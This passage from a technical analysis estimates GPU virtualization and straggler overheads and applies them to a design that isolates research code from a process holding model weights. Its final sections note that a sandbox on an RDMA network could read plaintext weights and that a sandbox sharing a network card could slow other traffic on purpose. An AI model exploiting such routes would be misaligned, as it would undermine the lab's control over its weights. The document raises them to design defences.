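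Network losses are a separate cost, and they depend on how much a job communicates. In the typical jobs that Lu and colleagues list, communication took between 10 and 32% as long as computation. Losing 9% of bandwidth makes a transfer 9.9% longer. If none of the communication overlapped with computation, a step would become

0.10 × 9.9% / 1.10 = 0.9%

longer in the first case and 2.4% longer in the second. Overlap would reduce both figures. A job-management layer inside the guest adds little. IBM ran Red Hat's version of Kubernetes on top of its virtual machines, and step times on 16 GPUs stayed within 4% of those without it, with some slightly faster.

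Irregular delays behave differently, because the whole group waits for its slowest member. Suppose every worker has a 10% chance, in each step, of taking 10% longer. The average worker then loses 1%. But if n workers have to finish before anyone can continue, the step loses 10% whenever at least one of them is late:

expected delay = 10% × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 1% for one worker, 5.7% for eight, and almost 10% for about 64 or more. The average delay per worker is 1% in every case.

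Frequent synchronization makes this worse. Suppose a step has 100 phases, and each worker has an independent 10% chance of a 10% delay in each phase. If 1,000 workers synchronize only at the end of the step, most of the delays average out, and the slowest worker finishes about 2% late. If they synchronize after every phase, some worker is delayed in every phase, and the step takes 10% longer. Real training falls between these two cases. Data-parallel groups combine their gradients once per step, while GPUs that split a single layer's matrix multiplication, usually in groups of eight or a few dozen, have to combine results in every layer.

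In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) measured how long GPUs waited for each other in nearly 300,000 collective operations while fine-tuning four language models on servers with up to eight GPUs. Identical GPUs with identical work reached the same operation hundreds or thousands of microseconds apart, and the wait took up nearly 40% of the time for communication within a layer. The last GPU to arrive changed from one operation to the next. Variation in the speed of matrix multiplication accounted for 78% of the wait, and changes in the GPUs' clock speed are a likely cause. Fixing the clocks reduced the wait but slowed training by up to 14%. In their model, the wait grows at least logarithmically with the number of GPUs.

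This variation arises in the GPUs, so a job has it with or without a hypervisor. It also means that small extra variations from a virtual machine hardly matter. Independent variations add as squares. If the GPUs' arrival times already have a standard deviation of 300 microseconds and the hypervisor adds an independent variation of 30, the total is

√(300² + 30²) = 301.5 microseconds.

Rare, long stalls are more dangerous. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) argues that small differences in arrival time can cascade into long delays for the whole job, and it tries to limit their spread instead of removing them. IBM saw an extreme case when its 768-GPU Granite job suddenly took almost three times as long per step. One of the 96 servers had a power fault and had cut its GPUs' power from about 400 watts to 150, so the other 95 had to wait for it.

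*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses timing records from 3,079 pretraining jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, to simulate how long the jobs would have taken without slow workers. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, twice the worst overhead IBM measured for virtual machines.

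Most of the delays came from the jobs themselves. In 39.3% of the jobs, more than half of the slowdown was due to the last group of GPUs in the pipeline, which calculated the loss as well as running its share of the layers. In other jobs, some GPUs received longer sequences than the rest. One sequence of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much computation in the attention layers as 32 sequences of 1,000. Faulty machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, although those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Larger jobs weren't noticeably slower than smaller ones, which Lin and colleagues attribute partly to closer supervision by engineers.

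An older remedy is to run a few spare workers and ignore the last results to arrive. Chen, Pan and colleagues proposed this in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016) after measuring slow workers among 100 GPUs. It suits jobs where each worker holds a complete copy of the model. Lin and colleagues argue that it would be too slow and expensive for language models, whose GPUs synchronize far more often. Each of these GPUs usually holds a part of the model that the others need, so the group can't continue if one is missing.

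### What carries over to a boundary around the weights

In all these comparisons, the entire training job runs inside the guest, so the research script and the weights share one virtual machine. The figures measure the overhead of isolating one cloud customer from another. They don't include any calls between research code and a separate weight process.

Part of the performance loss does apply to a split design. If a lab runs the weight process in its own virtual machine, with whole GPUs and a network card assigned to it, that machine needs the same direct transfers, pinned memory and device layout as a cloud customer's. With similar tuning, a reasonable estimate is a loss of 0 to 5%, but an untuned virtual machine could lose far more. The research code would run in another virtual machine or on another server, and would need neither a fast GPU link nor RDMA.

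Keeping research code off the RDMA network is also safer. An RDMA card can read a machine's memory without involving its operating system, so only the card's access rules would stop a sandbox on that network from reading plaintext weights in another server. An ordinary TCP connection is easily fast enough for text batches, losses and commands. The lab should also not give the two sides virtual functions on the same card. Alibaba found that one container's TCP traffic could slow another's RDMA traffic on a shared card. A research sandbox could cause such delays on purpose.

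The cloud figures don't cover the time each crossing takes, the review of GPU kernels, the compilation of graphs or the limits on results. They also exclude confidential mode, which adds its own slowdown and blocks the direct transfers that let these virtual machines keep up with bare metal.

The arithmetic of slow workers applies to the boundary as well. Suppose 1,000 weight processes each wait for a command from the research code at the start of every two-second step, and each command has a 0.1% chance of arriving 50 milliseconds late. The average process loses only 0.05 milliseconds. But the chance that at least one command is late is

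1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%,

so the expected delay is about 32 milliseconds per step, or 1.6%. The research code can avoid most of this by sending the commands and batches for several steps in advance, though it then can't base the next step on a loss it hasn't yet seen.
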